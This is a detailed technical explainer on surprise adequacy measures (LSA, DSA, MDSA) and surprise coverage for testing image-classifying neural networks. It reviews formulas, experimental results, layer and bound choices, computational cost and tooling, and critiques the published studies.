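LSA and DSA both require the traces of individual training inputs. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) worked with a network from Hyundai that assigns a class, such as lane marking, vehicle or road surface, to every pixel of a road scene. Each pixel has its own trace, so the first training set, with 16,549 images of 512 by 336 pixels, has about 2.8 billion traces. The team needed to summarize these traces so that they would not have to go back to every one for each new pixel.

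MDSA summarises a class by its mean trace and its covariance matrix. This matrix records how much each neuron's output varies and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. If μ is the mean trace of the class and S is its covariance matrix:

MDSA(x) = √[(a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)]

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication yields a single number. S⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. For one neuron, the formula reduces to the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. Training outputs of 0, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so an output of 1 has an MDSA of 0, and an output of 5 has an MDSA of 4.

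With more neurons, MDSA measures each difference from the mean relative to how much the class usually varies in that direction. Suppose two neurons vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with one of 0.5. An input that differs from the mean by 2 in only the first neuron scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1. One that differs by 2 in only the second scores 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, because a difference that large is rare in that neuron.

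MDSA also responds to unusual combinations of neuron outputs. If the outputs of two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, they normally rise and fall together. An input that puts both outputs one unit above their means scores 1.05. An input that puts the first output one unit above its mean and the second one unit below scores 3.16, although neither output is unusual on its own.

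The 2023 paper prints the MDSA formula with the covariance matrix instead of its inverse. This must be a slip, because the 2020 paper prints the inverse, and the 2023 paper includes a matrix inversion when it estimates how much computation MDSA takes. Anyone who implements the formula as printed in 2023 would multiply by the spread instead of dividing by it. For the two independent neurons, the scores would be 4 and 1 instead of 1 and 4, so common departures from the mean would look more surprising than rare ones.

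MDSA is based on a statistic that researchers had already used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. It assumes that the traces of a class form a single, roughly elliptical cloud with the most typical member at the centre. The plain and crossed 7s do not fit this assumption. Their outputs of 0, 1, 9 and 10 have a mean of 5, so an output of 5 gets an MDSA of 0, the lowest possible, while all four training images score between 0.77 and 0.96.

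The formula also needs more training traces than neurons, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. This may explain one of the 2023 results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 50,000 training images. When Kim and colleagues used a tenth of the training images, each class had about 50 traces for a layer of 64 neurons. The LSA calculation failed, and the MDSA ranking of the test images had a rank correlation of only 0.64 with the ranking from the full data. With three tenths of the images, or about 150 traces per class, the correlation was 0.96.

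### Agreement between the variants

The three variants can disagree even on the small example with classes A and B. The table gives their scores for the three inputs above, all assigned to class A, with a bandwidth of 1 for LSA.

| Trace of the input | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 3.86 | 0.5 | 4.04 |
| (−1.5, 0) | 3.51 | 0.375 | 4.04 |
| (1, −1.5) | 3.54 | 0.5 | 3.21 |

The input at (2.5, 0) ranks first or joint first under all three measures, but the ranking of the other inputs differs. Only DSA uses the position of class B, so the LSA and MDSA scores would not change if class B were much closer or did not exist.

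On real networks, LSA and MDSA tend to agree. In the 2023 experiments, their rank correlation was 0.67 on MNIST and between 0.85 and 0.94 on three other image collections. Scott's rule may be part of the reason, because it gives LSA wide bell curves whose shape comes from the same covariance matrix that MDSA uses.

DSA agreed less consistently with the other two measures. Its rank correlation on MNIST was 0.75 with LSA and 0.71 with MDSA, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlations fell to 0.10 and 0.23. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it requires the least computation. On CIFAR-10, however, a tester who switched from DSA to MDSA would choose largely different images.

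### When the predicted class is wrong

When the network misclassifies an input, the new trace is compared with the wrong group of training traces. This often helps, because the error itself raises the surprise. Suppose an input from class B has the trace (3.5, 0), close to the B trace at (4, 0), but the network assigns it to class A. Its reference point is then (1, 0), and its DSA is 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83. A correct prediction would have given a DSA of 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17.

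DSA doesn't help when an input's trace lies among those of the wrong class. If the same input had the trace (0.9, 0), its DSA as a member of class A would be 0.03, lower than any score in the table. The network would have processed the input almost exactly as it processes a genuine A, so a score based on that layer's traces could not distinguish the two.

Feinman and colleagues anticipated this problem and distinguished three places where an attack could leave an image's trace. If the trace is far from the training traces of the predicted class, density estimation detects the attack easily. If it is close to those traces and far from the boundary with the true class, detection is very difficult. If it is close to both classes and the boundary between them, the density may again be too high for density estimation to detect the attack, so they added the signal based on switching off neurons.

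DSA should help most near the boundary. A trace there may be close to its reference point, but the reference point is also close to the other class, so the ratio can still be high. Results for the Carlini-Wagner attack are consistent with this. The attack alters images as little as possible, so they are likely to end up just across the boundary. In the last hidden layer of the digit classifier that Kim and colleagues tested in 2018, LSA was generally lower for these images than for ordinary test images, with a ROC-AUC of 0.38. DSA from the same layer had a ROC-AUC of 0.99.

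Errors on the training data cause a different problem. Feinman and colleagues grouped the training inputs by their correct labels, but Kim and colleagues grouped them by the network's predictions. If the network mistakes some training deer for horses, their traces go into the horse group. A new deer that it also mistakes for a horse may then have a trace close to one of these and get a low surprise score. This hardly matters for a network that classifies nearly all its training data correctly, but a weaker network could make the same mistakes on new inputs without the score rising.

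## How do surprise values become a score for a whole test set?

Surprise coverage (SC) is the share of equal intervals of a chosen surprise range that contain at least one test input. The tester picks a lower bound L, an upper bound U and a number of intervals n, and calculates the surprise of every input in the test set T:

SC(T) = (number of intervals that contain the surprise of at least one input in T) ÷ n

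Each interval is (U − L) ÷ n wide. It includes its upper end but not its lower end, so a value on a border counts only once.

Suppose the range from 0 to 2 has four equal intervals, and four inputs have surprise values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7. The first three values fall between 0 and 0.5, and the last falls between 1.5 and 2. Two of the four intervals contain an input, so SC is 50%. The score is called LSC, DSC or MDSC, depending on whether the surprise values come from LSA, DSA or MDSA.

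SC depends on how widely the surprise values are spread, not on how high they are. Four inputs with surprises of 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 would all fall into the top interval and score 25%, half the first set's score, although they are far more surprising on average. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) describes DSC as a measure of test-set quality that is higher for inputs with complex features, but this is true only if those inputs also differ in surprise.

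Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe SC as a measure of diversity, but it captures only how inputs vary in their distance from the training data and ignores how they differ from each other. For example, a smudged 3 and a slanted 7 with the same surprise cover the same interval.

### One interval per input

Each input has one surprise value, so it can fill at most one interval. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 intervals throughout their coverage experiments, so 100 inputs could score at most 10%.

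Most inputs in a large test set add nothing to the score. In the 2018 experiments, the 10,000 MNIST test images filled 460 of the 1,000 intervals, for a DSC of 46.0%. A tester could keep one image from each filled interval, discard the other 9,540 and get the same score. For ordinary software, finding the smallest set of tests that preserves coverage is hard because each test covers many lines, but Kim and colleagues point out that SC doesn't have this problem.

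SC is no use for comparing single inputs, because any input within the range scores 1/n and any input outside it scores 0. Kim and colleagues found much the same problem in KMNC. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes two ways to rank inputs by coverage. The first ranks them by the coverage each achieves alone, so a neat 7 and a smudged 7 tie, and an input above the upper bound comes last even though it is the most surprising. The second ranks them by the coverage each adds to the inputs already chosen, which gives no further guidance once every reachable interval has an input.

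The documentation of the dnn-tip library advises against converting surprises to coverage in this way, based on its developers' experiments. The library still supports the conversion and offers an optional extra interval for all surprises above the upper bound.

It is also hard to know how to fill an empty interval. A developer can read a line of code that no test has run and write a test for it, but when no test input has a DSA between 1.200 and 1.202, a tester cannot tell from the score what such an image would look like, or whether one exists. Even after Kim and colleagues added thousands of adversarial examples to their test sets, no SC score in the 2018 paper exceeded 84.1%.

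### Choosing the bounds

Surprise has no natural maximum, so SC needs an upper bound. Kim and colleagues compare this with path coverage in ordinary software, where a program can have infinitely many paths and testers have to set a limit.

Changing the bound U can raise or lower the score. In the example with surprises of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7, raising U from 2 to 8 would put all four inputs into the lowest interval and halve SC to 25%. Lowering U to 0.4 would raise SC to 75%, although the most surprising input would no longer count.

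In the notes to their code, Kim, Feldt and Yoo warn that coverage may vary with the upper bound. The default bound is 2,000, the value they used for LSA on MNIST. With 1,000 intervals, each interval is 2 wide, as wide as the whole range they used for DSA. If a tester calculated DSC without changing the default, every input could fall in the first interval, giving a score of 0.1%.

The range in the 2018 formula always started at 0. This suits DSA and MDSA, which are never negative, but LSA can be negative. Inputs with a negative LSA are among the most familiar, and they filled no interval. In the 2023 version, Kim and colleagues added the lower bound L and set it to −180 for LSA on MNIST. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) had already used a lower bound. *FuzzInsight* (2026), a paper on fuzzing, still starts the range at 0 for all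 three variants.

Scores computed with different bounds on surprise are not comparable, even when they are similar. For Chauffeur, a network that predicts steering angles, Kim and colleagues used a layer of the same name in 2018 and 2023, but counted LSA values from 0 to 5 in 2018 and from −70 to 0 in 2023. No surprise value could count in both years, yet the original test images scored 48.9% in 2018 and 47.2% in 2023.

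The table compares the two papers on CIFAR-10. The later scores are for the original 10,000 test images plus 5,000 adversarial examples.

| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 82.27% | 81.88% |
| Layer | activation_3 | activation_6 |
| Range for LSA | 0 to 100 | −200 to 400 |
| LSC, test images | 46.2% | 34.3% |
| LSC, with adversarial examples | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Range for DSA | 0 to 2.0 | 0 to 2.5 |
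| DSC, test images | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| DSC, with adversarial examples | 84.1% | 80.3% |

The LSA intervals were six times as wide in 2023, which would tend to lower the score for the same surprises. But the layer and the trained network had changed too, so the bounds alone can't account for the difference.

### How much surprise is too much?

Kim and colleagues say a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". Zhang and colleagues change "overtly" to "overly" in their survey, which must be what Kim and colleagues meant.

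The tester decides where too much surprise begins by choosing U, since the formula doesn't determine it. Below that bound, every interval counts equally, so an input almost identical to a training image adds as much to the score as one just under U. A hundred moderately surprising inputs, the kind the slogan recommends, might fill only a few intervals and get a low score. SC measures how widely a set's inputs range, from ones like the training data to very different ones, not whether each input is good by the slogan's standard.

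Kim and colleagues want the upper bound to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as the traffic sign in a test of an animal classifier, but a high surprise value does not prove that an input is irrelevant. In their study of artificially altered road scenes, the more surprising images tended to be harder to recognise. Some barely distorted images also had high LSA or MDSA, and they suggest this is because the images' brownish tinge was rare in the training data. A bound low enough to exclude the unrecognisable scenes might also exclude these images, even though a car's camera could plausibly record them.

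A tester could show people images of increasing surprise and set U at the point where most of the images become unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues report only that they chose the bounds manually. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether surprise can approximate the boundaries of a model's behaviour.

### Adding inputs in steps

To check that SC responds to the variety of inputs, Kim and colleagues added new kinds of input to a test set and recalculated its coverage after each addition. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started with the 10,000 test images and added 1,000 adversarial examples at each of five steps. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM-A and BIM-B), JSMA and Carlini-Wagner (C&W). For MNIST in 2018, the table gives the coverage before and after all five steps, and the percentage points that each attack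 added:

| Measure | Before | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSC | 29.50% | +5.40 | +2.20 | +19.20 | +5.60 | +0.10 | 62.00% |
| DSC | 46.00% | +10.10 | +8.90 | +2.20 | +3.70 | +1.40 | 72.30% |
| NC | 42.73% | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | +2.42 | 45.45% |
| KMNC | 68.42% | +2.54 | +1.28 | +3.58 | +1.49 | +0.06 | 77.37% |
| NBC | 6.52% | +8.03 | +1.81 | +19.70 | +1.97 | +5.45 | 43.48% |
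| SNAC | 10.91% | +8.48 | 0 | +33.94 | +3.94 | 0 | 57.27% |

DSC rose by 26 percentage points and LSC by more than 32, while NC rose by less than three. In 2023, Kim and colleagues found that on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, NC stayed at 88.45% through all five steps, while DSC rose from 48.1% to 63.7% and MDSC from 44.0% to 85.2%.

For the steering networks, which have no classes and therefore no DSC, the researchers added synthetic images instead. In 2018, adding 700 road scenes, each with a black rectangle over part of the view, raised LSC for DAVE-2 from 30% to 42%. Another 700 scenes with several rectangles left it at 42%, and 700 with altered lighting raised it to 76%. In 2023, with the upper bound lowered from 150 to 80, the scenes with several rectangles added about seven points and those with altered lighting added fewer than six.

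The same attack can also affect coverage very differently in the two papers. On CIFAR-10, adding BIM-B examples raised LSC by 1.9 points in 2018 and by 39.1 points in 2023. The change of layer is a likely reason. In the 2018 attack-detection experiments, LSA separated BIM-B examples from ordinary images with a ROC-AUC of 0.77 at activation_3 and 0.997 at activation_6, the layer used for coverage in 2023. A tester using activation_3 would have concluded that these examples added almost no variety.

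The order of the steps also matters. The C&W examples were always added last, and in the 2018 MNIST results, adding 1,000 of them raised LSC by 0.1 points, or one interval. They may have resembled ordinary images, or the earlier attacks may already have covered the same intervals.

In the 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues conclude that SC is more sensitive to new inputs than the other measures. Their cut-off for a noticeable increase was 0.1 percentage points, which they describe as the smallest possible change for both SC and KMNC. This is correct for SC, where covering one new interval out of 1,000 raises the score by that amount. But KMNC counts 1,000 sections for every neuron, so on an MNIST network with 788 neurons, inputs must cover 788 new sections to raise the score by 0.1 points. They acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but it also makes SC look more sensitive.

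### Coverage of a growing set cannot fall

Once an interval contains an input, it stays covered when the tester adds more inputs. The same is true of a neuron the tests have activated or a section they have reached. Every measure in the experiment therefore had to rise or stay level at each step, whatever the new images were.

This undermines Kim and colleagues' claim, made in both papers, that SC is correlated with KMNC, NBC and SNAC but not with NC. After a reviewer asked about the 2018 experiment, they calculated rank correlations and published them on a web page, *SADL Experiment Result*. On MNIST, LSC and DSC each had a correlation of 1 with KMNC and NBC, 0.97 with SNAC and 0.93 with NC. The correlation with NC was nearly as high as the others because rank correlation ignores the size of the increases. Kim and colleagues add that each calculation uses only four to six points and that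 some of the correlations are not statistically significant.

The main problem, more than the small number of points, is that the number of images also rises at every step, from 10,000 to 15,000. Ranking the six MNIST test sets by size therefore gives the same order as ranking them by LSC or DSC. Size would have the same rank correlations with the other four measures, so by this test, counting the images would measure variety as well as SC does.

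The sizes of the increases are more informative, and they can differ between measures. When Kim and colleagues added the BIM-B examples to CIFAR-10 in 2018, SNAC rose by 33 points, DSC by 10 and LSC by 2. A better test would keep the number of images fixed and replace some of the ordinary images with adversarial ones. Coverage could then fall as well as rise, so two measures could rank the variety of the same two sets in opposite orders.

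## How stable and how costly are surprise values?

An input's surprise value depends on the layer and variant the tester chooses, and on randomness in the network's training. There is no true value to check it against, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers judge a choice of layer and variant by how useful its scores are. They usually use ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores separate deliberately altered images from ordinary ones. The choice that works best for this may not be the best for finding natural images that the network gets wrong.

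### Which layer to use

Feinman and colleagues took their traces from the last hidden layer because they expected it to be the most informative. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested this assumption on four image classifiers. They paired each of the three variants with four or five attacks per network, giving 57 combinations, and calculated surprise separately from each layer. Surprise from the deepest layer detected the adversarial examples best in only 17 of the 57.

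The best layer also changes with the attack. In the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, LSA computed from an early layer, pool_1, detected FGSM examples with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 and BIM-B examples with 0.79. For a later layer, activation_6, the figures were 0.64 and 0.997. The layer activation_5, between these two, did fairly well on both (0.84 and 0.96), but a tester would have to generate both kinds of example to discover this.

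Kim and colleagues concluded in 2018 that DSA benefits from deeper layers. Byun, Sharma and colleagues agreed in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), and added that LSA has more settings to tune. However, the larger experiment of 2023 showed no clear advantage for deeper layers.

Practical limits can also determine which layer is used. According to Weiss and Tonella, earlier LSA programs seem to have handled the difficulties of density estimation by using a layer with few neurons and ignoring neurons whose activations barely vary. A layer that makes the calculation possible may not be the best at separating unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

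### What a result below chance means

On the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, LSA had a ROC-AUC of 0.38 for Carlini-Wagner examples. This means that a randomly chosen Carlini-Wagner example would have a higher LSA than a randomly chosen ordinary image only 38% of the time. A tester who inspected the most surprising images first would therefore tend to see ordinary digits before adversarial ones.

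Such a score still contains some information, because reversing the order, so that the least surprising images come first, would raise the ROC-AUC to 0.62. But the tester would need known adversarial examples to find out that the order should be reversed, and the same reversal would ruin the results for FGSM, where high LSA indicates an attack. Of the 736 results that Kim and colleagues obtained in 2023 from all layers, variants and attacks, only 15 were below 0.5.

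Some of these results may come from the detector rather than from LSA itself. Kim and colleagues used a logistic regression, which turns a surprise value into a probability of attack. They fitted it to 1% of the images, which for MNIST means 100 ordinary images and 100 adversarial ones. This small sample determines whether the regression treats high or low surprise as a sign of attack. If it is fitted in the wrong direction, a ROC-AUC of 0.66 becomes 0.34.

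A detector that ranked examples in reverse would explain the variance filter's erratic effect on this layer. The ROC-AUC for Carlini-Wagner examples rose slowly with the number of neurons kept, from 0.61 with four to 0.69 with all 128, except at the default threshold, which kept 120 neurons and gave 0.34. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.34 into 0.66, which fits the rise. If this explanation is correct, dropping a few neurons hardly affected LSA, and the low score arose because the detector, trained on 200 images, learned the wrong direction.

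The 0.34 also conflicts with the text of the 2023 paper, which gives 37.96% for the same layer, attack and default threshold. Kim and colleagues had reported 37.96% in 2018 for an earlier network, so they probably carried that figure over into the 2023 text.

### How many neurons to drop

The variance filter had smaller effects on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Kim and colleagues got the highest ROC-AUC with a threshold of 0.001 in 18 of 30 combinations of variant and attack, but most differences were small. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was for LSA on FGSM examples, from 0.61 without a filter to 0.71, but the ROC-AUC for MDSA on BIM-A examples fell from 0.54 to 0.46.

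A threshold that suits one network can be useless for another, because layers differ in how much their outputs vary. A threshold of 0.01 removed one of the 128 neurons in the SVHN layer and all 128 in the CIFAR-10 layer. Kim and colleagues recommend filtering even for DSA and MDSA, which work without it, but a tester would have to find a suitable threshold for each network.

In the notes to their code, Kim and colleagues tell users to raise the threshold if the calculation stops with an error about infinite or missing values. This may clear the error, but the new scores come from fewer neurons, so the tester should recalculate any earlier scores at the new threshold before comparing them with the new ones.

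### Whether the variant matters

The choice of variant matters much more on some networks than on others. In 2023 experiments by Kim and colleagues, the rank correlation between LSA and DSA was 0.10 on CIFAR-10, 0.79 on CIFAR-100 and 0.86 on SVHN.

On CIFAR-10, whether LSA or DSA worked better depended on the attack. In the layer that Kim and colleagues used for the comparison, LSA detected BIM-B examples almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.996, while DSA scored 0.66. For Carlini-Wagner examples, LSA was no better than chance at 0.50, while DSA reached 0.80. MDSA performed almost the same as LSA on both attacks. A tester who calculated only MDSA, which Kim and colleagues recommend for general use, would have missed most of the Carlini-Wagner examples that DSA could detect.

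The disagreement may depend partly on the layer. In 2018, DSA's ROC-AUC for BIM-B examples on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.71 at activation_6 to 0.90 at activation_8, while LSA's was above 0.99 at both. The two variants might therefore have ranked the images more similarly in the deeper layer. The 2023 comparison used only one layer per network, so it cannot show whether the layer matters.

### Training the same network again

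Training begins with random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, even when their accuracy is nearly equal. Weiss and colleagues trained 100 networks of one design on MNIST to see how much this difference affects surprise values. For each network, they measured how well LSA and DSA separated the 10,000 ordinary test images from FGSM examples and from copies with more realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast or added shapes.

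| Altered images | Variant | Mean ROC-AUC | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | LSA | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Corrupted | LSA | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted | DSA | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

LSA's ROC-AUC on the adversarial images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963, depending only on which of the 100 networks was used. If a researcher trained one network and found that a new method beat LSA by 0.05, the difference could be due to an unlucky training run. DSA varied less and did better on average on both kinds of image.

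The corrupted images are a fairer test of the effect of retraining. An FGSM attack builds its examples for a particular network, so some of the variation on adversarial images may come from the attack. The corruptions did not depend on the network, and the range for LSA on the corrupted images was less than half as wide. Both variants were also much worse at detecting corrupted images, which are closer to what a camera or scanner would produce.

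Weiss and colleagues checked whether a different bandwidth would make LSA more stable. They recalculated LSA on the adversarial images with several bandwidths, and the choice greatly affected how much the ROC-AUC varied between networks. Scott's rule, the default, was already among the settings with low variation, as was Silverman's rule, a similar formula. Changing the bandwidth could therefore easily make LSA less stable, but may not make it much more stable.

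They advise averaging LSA over several independently trained networks. This suits a researcher comparing methods, but a developer about to release one network needs to know how that network responds. The average over 99 others could hide an input whose LSA is high only on this one.

Two networks can have the same ROC-AUC and still rank individual images differently, which matters for choosing test inputs. Weiss and colleagues also did not compare these rankings. They name their reliance on a single, small and clean dataset as the main limitation of their study, and call for repeating it with other data, networks and layers.

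### Why DSA is slow

To calculate DSA for one test input, a program measures the distance from the input's trace to every training trace of the predicted class. It then measures the distance from the nearest of those traces to every training trace of the other classes. Together, the two searches require one distance for each training input. With 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, that is 600 million distances, and doubling both sets would raise the total to 2.4 billion.

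LSA also uses the training traces for every new input, but only those of the predicted class, which are about a tenth of the total when there are ten classes. This is probably one reason why DSA took between five and twelve times as long as LSA in the timings of Kim and colleagues. Byun and colleagues describe LSA as the more computationally demanding of the two. That may be true for large layers, but Kim and colleagues' timings are for layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

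MDSA needs the training traces only once, to calculate the means and covariance matrices. Kim and colleagues estimate that this preparation takes about N × d² + d^2.373 steps for N traces and d neurons, where the second term is for inverting the covariance matrix. With 50,000 training images and a layer of 128 neurons, the first term is about 800 million and the second about 100,000. They expect the second term to dominate in complex networks because d^0.373 is typically larger than N, but this can't be right, since with 50,000 images it would take a layer of about four trillion neurons. The error doesn't affect their main point, which is that each new input then takes only about d² steps, however large the training set.

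The developers of dnn-tip warn that DSA scales badly to large training sets. Weiss and colleagues made it much faster without changing the scores. They rewrote the original code to calculate many distances in one operation, process several batches of inputs in parallel, and obtain an input's prediction and trace from a single pass through the network instead of two. The time for DSA on the MNIST test images fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds on a desktop computer, and from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop. The time for LSA fell from 10 seconds to 4 on the laptop but did not improve on the desktop. The number of distances still grows as before, so DSA will still become slow when the training set is large enough.

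### Calculating surprise from a sample

A tester can reduce the number of distances by using only some of the training data. Weiss and colleagues compared three ways to choose the sample:

- Uniform sampling picks training inputs at random, so common and rare traces keep roughly their original proportions.
- Unsurprising-first sampling keeps the inputs with the lowest LSA in each class, which should leave out noisy training images.
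- Neighbour-free sampling goes through each class and removes inputs whose traces lie within a small distance of one already kept. DSA depends on the nearest trace, so removing a near-duplicate should barely change it.

With a third of the training data, DSA's ROC-AUC on adversarial images fell by less than 1% under uniform or neighbour-free sampling and by less than 2% under unsurprising-first sampling. Uniform sampling was slightly better than the other two on corrupted images. It is also the simplest, whereas neighbour-free sampling may need a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the training set's size. For LSA, Weiss and colleagues tried only uniform sampling and found that half of the data was enough. Neighbour-free sampling would distort the density that LSA estimates, and LSA doesn't need outliers removed.

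The inputs that rank highest can change even if the ROC-AUC stays the same. To test this, Kim and colleagues ranked test images using uniform samples of the training data and compared each ranking with the one from the full data. The table gives the time in seconds with the full data and with a 10% sample, and the rank correlation between the two rankings.

| Images | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
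| MNIST | 84 → 12 (0.94) | 494 → 44 (0.88) | 8 → 6 (0.98) |
| SVHN | 325 → 50 (0.98) | 1,805 → 135 (0.92) | 16 → 10 (0.99) |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 → 17 (0.95) | 432 → 42 (0.80) | 26 → 10 (0.98) |
| CIFAR-100 | 27 → failed | 333 → 39 (0.83) | 20 → 11 (0.64) |
| ImageNet | 16,276 → failed | not reported | 15,304 → 1,617 (0.75) |

Sampling saves the most time for DSA, but it also changes DSA's rankings the most on the three ten-class datasets. If the sample omits an input's nearest training trace, the next nearest may be much further away. MDSA depends on each class's mean and covariance, which hardly change as long as the sample contains enough images from that class. A tenth of the data contained too few images per class on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it leaves only about 130 per class.

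The largest test used ImageNet, which has almost 1.3 million training images. Kim and colleagues calculated the surprise of 50,000 images using InceptionV3, a pretrained network with 93 activation layers. MDSA took more than four hours with all the training data and about 26 minutes with a tenth of it. They conclude from this that calculating surprise is practical for large datasets. But the 10% sample's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, so a tester who labels the 100 most surprising images might get a noticeably different 100. A 30% sample seems a better compromise, since it took 78 minutes and had a correlation of 0.96.

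MDSA's speed mattered little here, because LSA took only about 6% longer on the full data. Both methods spent about 70% of their time running the training images through the network to obtain their traces, and a faster formula can't shorten that step. DSA would also have needed to compute 64 billion distances.

### Software and its users

Weiss and colleagues examined the papers that had cited the original work on surprise adequacy by January 2021, a little over two years after it appeared. Only 15 of the 83 valid papers in English used surprise in an experiment. Seven of these used it as a baseline for other methods, which generally outperformed it, though those methods were designed for tasks such as prioritising inputs, not for judging a test set. Four used it to validate existing techniques, and four made it part of a new technique.

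The original program from Kim and colleagues calculates LSA and DSA but was built for Python 3.5 and TensorFlow 1.9, which are long out of date. Since April 2021, its notes have directed users to the faster version by Weiss and colleagues. dnn-tip includes MDSA and the multimodal variants, and lets users run DSA on a sample or on several processor cores. DSA can briefly need enough memory to crash the program, so dnn-tip's developers suggest increasing the computer's swap space, the disk space it uses when memory runs out.

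The newest tool, *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), runs several families of adequacy measures from one command. It calculates LSA, DSA, neuron coverage and its refinements, and several measures based on input features, decision boundaries or deliberately altered models. It works with networks built in the Keras programming library and reports how long the preparation and scoring took. It doesn't include MDSA, so researchers would need a second tool to repeat the 2023 experiments of Kim and colleagues with all three variants.

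ADEPT can also choose the layer for LSA and DSA if the user doesn't name one. This is convenient, but the layer is one of the choices that affect the result most, and a newcomer may not realise that it was set automatically. Kao and colleagues describe how the tool works but don't test whether its default settings give useful scores.

Kao and colleagues base their case for a common tool partly on interviews with people who test neural networks in industry. For *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (2025), You, Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 developers about the difficulties of testing systems that keep changing, the solutions they use and the support they would like. Kao and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that testing measures and tools are hard to use because each works differently, few fit into existing software and some have no public code.

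A common tool would address those complaints, but it would not reduce the work that frequent updates require. Retraining a network changes its traces, so the developer has to run the training data through it again and repeat the preparation, a drawback that Kim and colleagues also point out. ADEPT can store traces and reuse them, which saves time when a developer scores a second test set on the same network, but the stored traces are useless once the network changes.

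## Does surprise predict which inputs a model gets wrong?

Neural networks tend to make more errors on surprising inputs than on familiar ones. But a tester can usually find the errors sooner by checking how confident the network is in each prediction, which takes about a second for a whole test set of digits.

### The first experiments

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise predicts errors in two classifiers, one 99.31% accurate on MNIST and the other 82.27% accurate on CIFAR-10. They sorted the test images by surprise and added them to a set in steps, starting with the least surprising and measuring accuracy on the set at each step. They then repeated this starting with the most surprising images. For comparison, they also added the images in random order and averaged the results of 20 runs. Sets with more of the surprising images had lower accuracy. In 2023, Kim and colleagues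 repeated the experiment with MDSA and more image datasets, and concluded that surprise can reliably predict whether a network is right.

Random order is an easy baseline, because any score related to errors should beat it. Neither experiment compared surprise with the network's confidence. High surprise also doesn't make an error likely. The MNIST classifier got only 69 of 10,000 images wrong, so even if all 69 were among the 1,000 most surprising, it would still have classified 93% of those 1,000 correctly.

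Their other evidence from 2018 comes from adversarial examples. For each of five attacks, they altered the 10,000 test images, fitted a logistic regression to the surprise values of 1,000 originals and 1,000 altered images, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the ROC-AUC when DSA is calculated from all of a network's neurons.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
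| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

DSA separated adversarial digits from original ones almost perfectly but performed much worse on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Choosing the best single layer for each attack raised four of the five CIFAR-10 scores. The exception was BIM-A, where no single layer matched the earlier score of 0.729.

### Altered, unfamiliar and misclassified inputs

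Detecting an altered input is a different task from detecting a wrong prediction, so these results don't show that surprise finds errors. A postal scanner may correctly read a 7 that someone has tampered with, and it may misread a hastily written 7 that no one has altered. A tester may also want to reject an out-of-distribution image regardless of how the scanner classifies it.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment on detecting adversarial examples, the network misclassified almost 18% of the ordinary test images. These still counted as ordinary, so a detector did worse if it gave them high scores. Even if every adversarial example fooled the network, a score that perfectly identified wrong predictions and responded to nothing else would have a ROC-AUC of only 0.91. DSA reached 0.928 on the Carlini-Wagner examples, so it must have responded to something in the altered images besides the misclassification.

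In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) tested more directly whether scores detect errors or only alterations. They ran the FGSM attack step by step on 100 images from each of two collections. For each image, they kept the first version that the network misclassified and the version from one step earlier, which was also altered but still classified correctly. None of the scores they tried, including LSA, DSA and several measures of confidence, distinguished the two versions well.

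This is a very hard test because the two versions differ by a single step of the attack. It still shows that a score can be good for detecting altered inputs but poor for predicting whether the alteration caused the model to make an error.

### Confidence as a rival score

A classifier's last step, called softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest error score is 1 minus the highest probability. If the classifier gives 0.8 to cat, 0.1 to dog and 0.1 to lorry, the score is 0.2.

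Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a score that uses all the probabilities:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the N classes. For the cat, DeepGini is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. This is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's probabilities would differ. DeepGini is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when every class is equally likely.

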